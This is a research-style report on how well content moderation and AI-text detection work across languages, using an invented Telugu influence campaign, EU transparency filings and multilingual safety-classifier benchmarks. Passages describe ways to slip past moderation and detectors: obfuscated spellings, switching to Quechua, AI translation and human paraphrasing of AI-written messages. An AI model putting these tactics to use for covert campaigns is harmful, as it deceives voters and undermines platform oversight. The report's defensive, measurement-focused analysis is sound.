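The companies that run Facebook, X and TikTok moderate rumours that surface there. They use both software and human reviewers to decide which posts to remove, show to fewer people or leave alone. Most research on how well this works in different languages concerns hate speech, harassment and ordinary misinformation, and only some of the findings apply to covert campaigns.

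### One Telugu post, four steps

Suppose the consultancy in the invented Telugu campaign also posts its election-rigging rumour on Facebook. Its fake voters write Telugu in Latin letters (transliteration) and mix in English words (code-mixing).

Software first has to identify the language of a post. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in language technology, who described errors at this step. Some tools label a post as English because it uses Latin letters. Others can't tell mixed Tamil and English from mixed Telugu and English, since Tamil and Telugu share many word roots. These errors can send a post to the wrong software or to a reviewer who can't read it.

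Second, the platform either translates the post or gives it to a multilingual model, which works on many languages directly. Translation is weak on slang and dialect. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate tended to use an outdated form of Sheng, the fast-changing mixture of Swahili and English that young Kenyans speak. Multilingual models break words into pieces that they learned mostly from languages with plenty of text. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A model that splits it in the wrong places is likely to misread it.

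A classifier scores how likely a post is to break a rule. Tamil specialists described software that reduced a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to the root for "sprout" and so ignored it. Political code words also change quickly. Around Kenya's 2007 election, people used *madoadoa* ("spots") to incite hatred, and by the 2022 election they were using a phrase from a popular song.

The score largely decides what happens next. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company's AI typically takes no action, shows a post to fewer people or removes it. The AI also picks posts for human review based on severity, how widely they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. If the Telugu post gets a low score, it stays online, and a human will probably not review it unless a user reports it. Ranking by spread also puts small languages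 at a disadvantage. A rumour that reached all 5,000 speakers of a language would rank far below an English video with five million views on spread, unless Meta adjusts for community size.

Fourth, a person may review the post. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, draws on interviews with moderators who had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. That allows 25 to 36 seconds for each in a seven-hour day. Tunisian moderators received posts from the Gulf, in dialects they knew less well. Kenyans reviewed most of the Kiswahili (Swahili) content, including posts from Tanzania, because outsourcing firms wanted to avoid visa rules. Some Tamil moderators read English machine translations without knowing which language the posts were written in. A moderator with 30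 seconds to read a translated sentence about ballots is unlikely to work out that 60 accounts are spreading the same rumour.

Reviewers' decisions then help to train the software, so a Kenyan's misreading of a Tanzanian post can also teach the classifier the wrong lesson.

In these examples, the specialists were often describing models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which are several years old and much smaller than the language models of 2026. Current models probably handle mixed languages and odd spellings much better, but they don't help a reviewer who has half a minute to judge a post under rules written for another country.

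### Four languages and 562 users

Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months comparing content moderation in four languages. They interviewed users, moderators, campaigners and company staff, held roundtables and focus groups, and worked with a local organisation in each region. They also surveyed 562 frequent social media users online between April 2024 and March 2025. The numbers of respondents in the table are inferred from the published percentages.

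| Language | Countries | Speakers | Respondents | Had posts removed or restricted | Worried about misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | About 100 million | 111 | 41% | 75% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | About 80 million | 143 | 22% | 79% |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | About 80 million | 147 | 58% | 81% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | About 10 million | 161 | 42% | 71% |

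Interviewees described many examples of harm that platforms missed. Tamil speakers said moderators left up caste-based abuse, which American companies' rules did not list as a form of targeted harassment. Former Quechua moderators worked from rules that companies had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They let harmful posts through because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so matched no rule.

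Users also described removals that seemed wrong. One person repeatedly reported harassment without result, then posted screenshots of the abuse, which the platform removed. North African users said platforms often restricted their posts about the war in Gaza. About two-thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost posts thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions.

The survey is weaker evidence than the interviews. It had no English-speaking comparison group, so it can't show that 58 per cent is unusually high. People who had lost posts may have been keener to answer, and users seldom know why a platform removed something. Language may not explain the differences between groups either. Elswah and colleagues suggest that governments' legal powers to demand removals may explain part of the Tamil result. In the interviews, moderators and company staff could describe causes first-hand.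 One company representative said the company had sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. An American policy lead said staff adapted enforcement to Tamil only during a crisis or under government pressure.

Some Quechua speakers use the gap to their advantage, telling Elswah and colleagues that they could post a comment in Quechua if a platform was likely to remove it in Spanish. An influence operator could do the same, using an AI model to translate. But the researchers don't say how many interviewees had tried this, and nobody tested it by posting matching messages in both languages. The users also had an innocent reason, since they felt that moderation treated them unfairly. Unless an operator was targeting Quechua speakers, they would gain less from posting in Quechua, because a Spanish post can reach far more voters in Peru.

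### Scarce data or companies' choices

Company representatives told Elswah and colleagues that tools for low-resource languages are difficult and expensive to build because there is little training data and research. Shahid and colleagues agree that data are scarce, but they argue that companies cause much of the scarcity and that more data would not be enough.

The 22 interviewees included six specialists in Tamil, six in Swahili, five in Maghrebi Arabic and three in Quechua. Four had worked on moderation and abuse prevention at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Researchers complained that platforms hold billions of posts but have cut off outsiders' access to them. Meta, for example, closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts. A TikTok employee said companies had become more cautious about sharing data because they were competing to build language models. Some researchers had stopped studying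 online harm in their regions as a result.

Others blamed money. A former Meta employee said the trust and safety team had put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. A Quechua linguist who approached Google about building better data said the company suggested working for free. Some interviewees also thought the tools were badly designed for their languages. The same linguist got much better results from software that split words according to Quechua grammar, which suggests that part of the problem can be solved without huge amounts of text.

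People who disagree about whether scarce data explains weak moderation partly mean different things by "data". Facebook must hold an enormous number of Tamil posts, but labelled ones are scarce. A company can pay Tamil speakers to label more, so the shortage is mostly a result of how much companies choose to spend. Quechua is harder. Far fewer people speak it, its varieties differ greatly, and its spelling varies, so even a company willing to spend heavily would struggle to collect enough text. As language models need fewer labelled examples, scarcity will explain less of the gap with English in either language, though companies will still need native speakers to check the results.

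One reservation about these interviews is that many of the specialists are academics who would benefit from more data and funding. The interviews also share an author with the CDT study, cover the same four languages and had support from the same non-profit, the Internet Society, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

Companies told Elswah and colleagues that they apply the same rules everywhere because uniform rules are workable at the scale of billions of posts, treat users equally and make it harder for authoritarian governments to demand special treatment. TikTok does adapt some rules to each country, so Kenyans may post about khat, a stimulant plant, while Tanzanians may not. But adapting rules to local norms can also mean suppressing posts about women's rights or gay people. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian forum, has moderators review posts from their own countries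 and relies less on software. Its users seem satisfied, but it has only about three million.

### What platforms report to the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year. The first reports in a common format came out in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flags.

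Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked eight platforms' filings for the second half of 2025. The table gives five of the overall results and shows how each platform broke them down.

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | All 24 languages |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | All 24 languages |
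| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| YouTube, user posts | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |

Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100 per cent despite missing nearly half of all violations. This is possible because violations are rare. If one post in 100 broke the rules, a program that flagged nothing would still be 99 per cent accurate.

The other figures are not safe to compare either. YouTube's recall is so low that the company is probably measuring something different from the others. X's recall is close to perfect, but its entries in the EU's database of moderation decisions cast doubt on that figure. Nearly all of them record that a person made the decision on the day of the post without help from software, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

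A breakdown by country is a poor substitute for one by language. Many people in Estonia speak Russian, so a figure for Estonia combines Estonian and Russian. Russian, Arabic, Turkish and Armenian are not official EU languages, so even a perfect filing would leave them out. The Russian campaign that invented Ani, the young Armenian in Berlin, partly targeted people whose language the filings don't cover.

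Meta's filing for the first half of 2025 allows a comparison between languages because it reports, for each one, what percentage of the Facebook posts removed by software were later restored. The next table lists these percentages alongside the number of moderators TikTok reported for each language in the first half of 2024, according to Euronews (2024).

| Language | Facebook's automated removals later reversed | TikTok's moderators |
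|---|---|---|
| English | 10.7% | Fewer than in late 2023 |
| German | 18.5% | Fewer than in late 2023 |
| Croatian | 6.8% | 8, who also covered Serbian |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 6 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Maltese | 24.7% | 0 |

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU at the time. It said it covered at least one official language of every member state, which could be true even if it had no moderators for Irish or Maltese, because English is also official in Ireland and Malta.

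The Facebook percentages do not follow the size of the language. Maltese has the highest of the 24, but Italian (23.1 per cent) and Spanish (20.6 per cent) come next, and 12 languages have a lower percentage than English. A low figure may mean the software makes few mistakes, or that few users appeal against them. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts the software removes are removed by mistake. If half the affected users appeal and win, the published rate is 10 per cent. If only a quarter do, it is 5 per cent, although the software is no better. Meta calls the rate only "directionally approximate", since some errors stay uncorrected and some restored posts had not been removed in error. The rate also leaves out harmful posts that the software never removed.

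Staff numbers are hard to interpret as well. A moderator who reads three languages can be counted under all three. Meta listed all its EU moderators as proficient in English, though only 4 per cent worked solely in English, and X reported a number of English-speaking moderators slightly higher than its total number of moderators. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators as needing no particular language but did not explain what they did.

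TikTok is relying less on human moderators. In the first half of 2026, software made 94.1 per cent of its 104 million removals without human review, according to Social Media Today. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) puts the number of EU moderators at 3,738, about 41 per cent below the 2024 figure. Software can work in languages for which TikTok has no staff, so the cut may not have made moderation in Maltese worse, but TikTok would have difficulty checking this without staff who read Maltese.

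### From hate speech to covert campaigns

A platform can detect a covert campaign from the content of its posts or the behaviour of its accounts. The language gap mainly affects detection from content. A slur can break a rule by itself, but a post saying that officials will rig an election may be sincere and permissible, so even excellent moderation in Telugu might leave the consultancy's rumour online. Meta's account-based methods don't depend on language, so the CDT study is not evidence that Meta would miss a Telugu network on Facebook.

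Weak moderation gives investigators fewer leads, especially on small campaigns. Suppose a classifier flags one campaign post in 20 in English but only one in 100 in Telugu, and flags each post independently. With 300 posts, at least one flag is almost certain in English and 95 per cent likely in Telugu. With 30 posts, the chances are 79 per cent in English and 26 per cent in Telugu. A flag may not lead to further investigation, because a moderator may delete the post without looking at the account or the accounts connected to it.

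User reports are another source of leads. About 67 per cent of the CDT respondents had reported a post, but Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports. People who expect no answer probably stop reporting. Once investigators have found a suspicious group of accounts, someone has to read the posts to tell a political operation from a fan club or a scam.

Users who fear wrongful removal learn to evade moderation. Tamil speakers put spaces or asterisks inside words, and North African users replaced letters with numbers, wrote Arabic without its dots, used a watermelon emoji to mean Palestine and uploaded random material alongside posts they thought were at risk. A covert operator might do the same to avoid detection, so a system that treated these tactics as suspicious would flag many ordinary people.

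Organised reporting is similarly hard to interpret. North African and Kiswahili-speaking users gathered large groups to report harmful pages that platforms had failed to remove. In a platform's records, their reports might look much like those Chinese operators filed against the dissident Hui Bo.

These studies suggest that, in languages other than English, platforms are likely to get fewer leads on influence operations from content and to judge those leads less well. Their methods for finding fake accounts should be affected much less. None of this applies to private WhatsApp chats, which WhatsApp can't read.

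### Measuring moderation by language

Shahid and colleagues want regulators to require platforms to publish precision and recall for low-resource languages, using tests that local experts design. Elswah and colleagues ask platforms to tell users whether a person or a program removed their post, and whether the program was trained on the post's language. Trujillo and colleagues want software to check every EU filing for errors before publication, and want more precise definitions of terms such as "automated".

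The EU's database of moderation decisions received about 630 million entries from the eight platforms in the second half of 2025, but it has a gap. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of the database, points out that platforms don't have to record the language of the content they moderate. Researchers therefore can't use it to count how many Estonian posts a platform removed. Snapchat says it generally doesn't track language and that doing so is impossible for some kinds of content. This explanation is reasonable for a photograph without words, but less so for a written comment.

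Precision takes fairly little work to measure, because native speakers need to read only the posts that the software flagged. Recall takes much more, because they also have to find the violations it missed. If one post in 200 breaks the rules, a random sample of 5,000 contains about 25 violations. If the software caught half of them, the margin of error for its recall would be about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to five points would require a sample of about 77,000 posts. Measuring recall costs roughly the same in Maltese as in German, so a company has little commercial reason to pay for it in a language with half a million speakers.

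Sampling widely viewed posts more heavily, as Science Feedback did in its study of misinformation in four European countries, would be a less expensive way to measure what users see. Regulators could also choose which languages to sample based on how many people use them on each platform rather than on official status. In the EU, that would probably add Russian, Arabic and Turkish.

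## How classifiers perform across languages

Platforms choose how to measure their own errors, so their figures are hard to compare between languages. In controlled tests, researchers give every system the same examples and know the right answers in advance. They have run these tests on classifiers that flag harmful prompts, chatbot answers or posts, and on detectors that judge whether AI wrote a text.

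### A translated test in 17 languages

Researchers have tested many recent moderation models on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 exchanges between users and chatbots. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (*PolyGuard*, 2025) had GPT-4o translate English exchanges into 16 other languages, then copied the English labels, harmful or safe, onto the translations.

Annotators checked 50 examples per language, drawn from the test and from the training data for Kumar and colleagues' own classifier. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average and nearly always found a translation as harmful as its original. They agreed much less about what was harmful (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of a classifier's apparent errors are probably cases that people would dispute too.

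Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0* how a small open-weight model from their company, Astroware AI, judged the chatbot answers in this set. A perfect F1 score is 100.

| Language | F1 | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.1 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 85.5 | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 83.1 | 6.0% | 7.5% |
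| Arabic | 82.7 | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 73.9 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 64.2 | 12.8% | 22.2% |

Poor translation is probably not why the model did so badly in Hindi, because annotators rated the Hindi translations highest of all 16 languages. The scores may overstate the model's performance in every language, since Lenin and colleagues used its failures on this test to generate extra training examples. Telugu is missing because Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages, for which they had no good enough translation models.

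A classifier can also learn to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger if its developers translate only harmful training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early design with this problem, which confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers fixed it by including harmless examples in every language as well.

### How many flags are right

One in six answers in that test is harmful. The share is far lower in most real collections of messages, so a flagged message there is much less likely to be harmful.

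Suppose a fact-checking group screens 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. In a well-served language, its classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. In a badly served language, it catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 15 per cent. The group has time to read only 300 of the flagged messages, which it picks at random.

| | Well-served language | Badly served language |
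|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 495 | 1,485 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 4% |
| Harmful messages the group finds | 46 | 12 |

The classifier catches two-thirds as many harmful messages in the badly served language as in the well-served one, but the group finds only about a quarter as many. Its reviewers also read about 25 false alarms for every real case, so they may be tempted to skim. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce the number of flags, but the group would miss more harmful messages. For half the flags to be right while the classifier still caught 60 per cent of harmful messages, it could wrongly flag only about 0.6 per cent of harmless ones.

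These invented rates are close to measured ones. At the error rates in the HaloGuard table, about 80 per cent of English flags and 55 per cent of Hindi flags in the test would be correct. If only 1 per cent of the answers were harmful, those shares would fall to 17 and 6 per cent.

A classifier can also fail by flagging too little. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several moderation models reach high precision on multilingual tests because they under-flag content in languages other than English. A team reviewing content in one of these languages then receives a short list of mostly correct flags and may conclude that its speakers have few problems.

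### A test that native speakers wrote

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used test cases that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. Each language had about 140 hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and several hundred harmless statements that resembled hate, such as one quoting an insult to condemn it. These tests are a useful comparison for influence operations because a rumour about rigged ballots also contains no forbidden words.

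They tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of the moderation model Qwen3Guard, and Kumar and colleagues' classifier, PolyGuard. The table shows how often each of the three moderation models scored a hateful statement higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives a roughly comparable score for individual native speakers.

| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
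|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Mandarin | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Across 11 languages, the five systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled more than half of the harmless statements as hateful. The large Qwen3Guard missed 9 per cent of the hateful statements in English, 63 per cent in Arabic and 77 per cent in romanised Hindi. PolyGuard missed under 1 per cent in English but also flagged 61 per cent of the harmless statements.

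Chance alone will produce some gap between the best and worst language in any such test. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system had a true error rate of 10 per cent in each of ten languages, and researchers tested 100 cases per language, the best and worst results would still differ by about nine percentage points on average. The gaps for Arabic and romanised Hindi are much too large to be explained by chance.

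The developers built these models to judge requests to a chatbot, not hateful posts, so the models would probably do better at their intended job. Sabadin and Harding also work for Tuteliq, which builds its own safety systems. But the test used public data and openly available models, so other researchers can repeat it.

### Whether newer models are closing the gap

Average scores have risen quickly. On the chatbot answers in PolyGuardPrompts, Kumar and colleagues' best model scored 74 in April 2025, and Lenin and colleagues' much smaller model scored 83 in November 2026. But an average can rise even if scores in the worst-served languages don't improve. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, therefore propose dividing a model's score in each language by its score in English. By that measure, the HaloGuard model scores 0.95 in Arabic,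 0.85 in Thai and 0.74 in Hindi.

The results of the native-speaker test were less encouraging. In nine of the 11 languages, the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the two larger models. Arabic and romanised Hindi barely improved, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew from about 0.2 to about 0.3. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on both languages, so adding a language to the training data was not enough to ensure good results.

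Classifier scores for Arabic are close to those for English on the translated test but close to chance on the native-speaker test. The two tests used different models and covered different kinds of harm, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that translated threats and insults keep their English form, which a model trained mostly on English can recognise. Nicholas and Bhatia warned in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023) that models were learning smaller languages through their links to English. For example, a model that associates doves with peace might misread *uso*, the Basque word for dove, which people often use as a homophobic insult. A test set translated from English would probably not contain that insult.

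Together, the results suggest that the gap is now small for European and East Asian languages on translated tests but still wide for Hindi and, on harder material, for Arabic. None of these tests includes the largest commercial models of late 2026. Those models probably read romanised Hindi much better, but running one on every post would cost far more. Neither test provides scores for languages such as Telugu.

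More tests in the users' own words would help. *PL-Guard* (2025) provides a hand-labelled dataset for Polish and raises concerns about how heavily PolyGuard depended on machine translation. An AI model's refusals can also be less reliable in some languages than in English, according to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026).

### Detecting AI-written text

Some detectors of AI-written text use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing.

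*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) is the test closest to messaging. It uses about 58,000 human texts in 22 languages from Telegram, WhatsApp, Twitter, Discord and Gab, a social network. Most date from before 2020, when AI could not yet write convincingly in many languages. Seven AI models then rewrote each text three times in succession in its original language, and only the last version served as the AI text. None of the texts were machine-translated, and the human and AI texts covered the same subjects, so a detector could not tell them apart by topic.

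The best detector that Macko and colleagues trained on this material scored 0.98 overall, where 0.5 is guessing, and at least 0.90 in every language, including Irish and Scottish Gaelic, which were not in the training data. Ready-made detectors reached about 0.75. Detectors trained only on English Telegram posts scored 0.97 on Hungarian posts but 0.81 on Arabic and 0.73 on Chinese. Adding Spanish and Russian to the training data raised the Arabic and Chinese scores to 0.89 and 0.86.

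The WhatsApp results rest on less data. The texts came from public groups, and only English, Spanish and Portuguese had enough of them for separate scores. The Hungarian test set contained 22 WhatsApp texts. *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark for Central European languages, criticises MultiSocial for such uneven sample sizes, which make languages hard to compare. The AI texts were also often longer than the originals (GPT-3.5's averaged 21 words against 13), so detectors may have learned to use length as a cue.

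The seven AI models in MultiSocial are now badly out of date. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on text produced by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max in eight widely used languages. When the test resembled the training data, the best trained detector scored above 99 per cent in all eight, leaving almost no gap between them. However, the texts were academic papers, news, novels, encyclopedia entries and web pages, not chat messages.

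*IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors of AI-generated text in Telugu, Hindi and Tamil. It pairs human-written articles, film reviews and creative writing with new texts from GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Trained detectors did well on familiar material, while statistical detectors did much worse when the text came from an unfamiliar AI model or had been altered. Alterations hurt detection most in Hindi.

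That test has little bearing on the invented Telugu campaign, because short messages that mix Telugu with English words would not have qualified for it. Every text had at least 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Devalla and colleagues discarded any with more than 5 per cent of its tokens outside the language's own script. Some of the Telugu texts they used as human writing came from current websites, whose writers may have used AI. Junchao Wu of the University of Macau was a lead author of both this test and DetectRL-X, so the two are not fully independent.

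### Why chat messages are harder to judge

A short message gives a detector little evidence. If each word contributed independently, an average over 16 words would be about five times as noisy as one over 400. The typical WhatsApp text in MultiSocial had 18 words. When DetectRL-X also required detectors to recognise human writing that AI had improved, the best one scored 66 per cent on the shortest texts (64 tokens) and 97 per cent on the longest (512 tokens).

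A real person may forward a message that an AI wrote for an operator, and neither a detector nor a reader can tell from the text who originated it. Meaning can also depend on the sender. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult and innocent from a brother planning a surprise. A tipline often receives only the text. Seeing many copies of a message doesn't help either, because a classifier that gets one wrong will get every exact copy wrong.

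Translation causes both false positives and false negatives. Many people in a diaspora write in one language and use AI to translate into another, so a detector may correctly find AI wording in a sincere message. Moderation tools also perform worse on requests that combine several languages. On such requests, PolyGuard's F1 score fell from 94 to 89, and the score for OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 83 to 74.

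Human editing makes AI text harder to tell apart from human writing. In DetectRL-X, the best trained detector's score fell from nearly 100 per cent to 73 per cent after software paraphrased the text. The score also depends on the threshold, and was 64 per cent on paraphrased text when Wu and colleagues allowed detectors to wrongly accuse only 1 per cent of human writers. The consultancy in the Telugu example has a native speaker tidy all 300 messages, and no benchmark has measured how much such editing helps an operator.

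Even a perfect detector would only identify AI-written text, not covert influence. As more people use AI for ordinary messages, a positive result becomes weaker evidence of an influence operation.

### Judging accounts instead of messages

Detection becomes more reliable when a monitor can group messages by sender. Suppose a detector of AI-written Telugu catches 60 per cent of AI messages and wrongly flags 15 per cent of human ones, and operators use AI to run 1 per cent of accounts. A flag on a single message is then right 4 per cent of the time. If the monitor has 20 messages from each account and picks out accounts with at least eight flags, she will catch 98 per cent of the AI-run accounts and wrongly pick out 0.6 per cent of the others. About 63 per cent of the accounts she picks out will be AI-run.

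The consultancy's phones sent only five messages each. If the monitor looked for at least three flags among those five, about 21 per cent of the accounts she identified as fake would actually be fake. The calculation is also valid only if the detector's mistakes are independent. An honest person who writes every message through an AI translator would be flagged repeatedly, and the monitor might become confident that the person was a fake.

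Behaviour can be stronger evidence because some patterns are rare among ordinary people. Suppose half of an operator's accounts, but only one ordinary account in 1,000, joined the same dozen groups within an hour. If operators again ran 1 per cent of accounts, they would run about 83 per cent of the accounts with that pattern. Like a limit on sending speed, this test would work as well in Telugu as in English. Meta's success in finding networks that used AI, and the Telegram bots whose comments were almost all unique, also suggest that behaviour can be stronger evidence.

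In a related proposal, Sabadin and colleagues suggest that classifiers should look for what a message does, such as asking for money or secrecy, because people do these things in every language. They present this as an untested hypothesis, and it concerns message content rather than account activity. A classifier would still have to understand Telugu to recognise a request for secrecy in that language.

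None of these benchmarks includes account records, so the case for preferring account evidence rests on reasoning and on examples that companies and researchers chose to publish. The advantage also disappears if operators pay real members to post. A fair comparison would need texts and account histories from the same known operations, in several languages, along with a large sample of ordinary users, and platforms hold most of those records.
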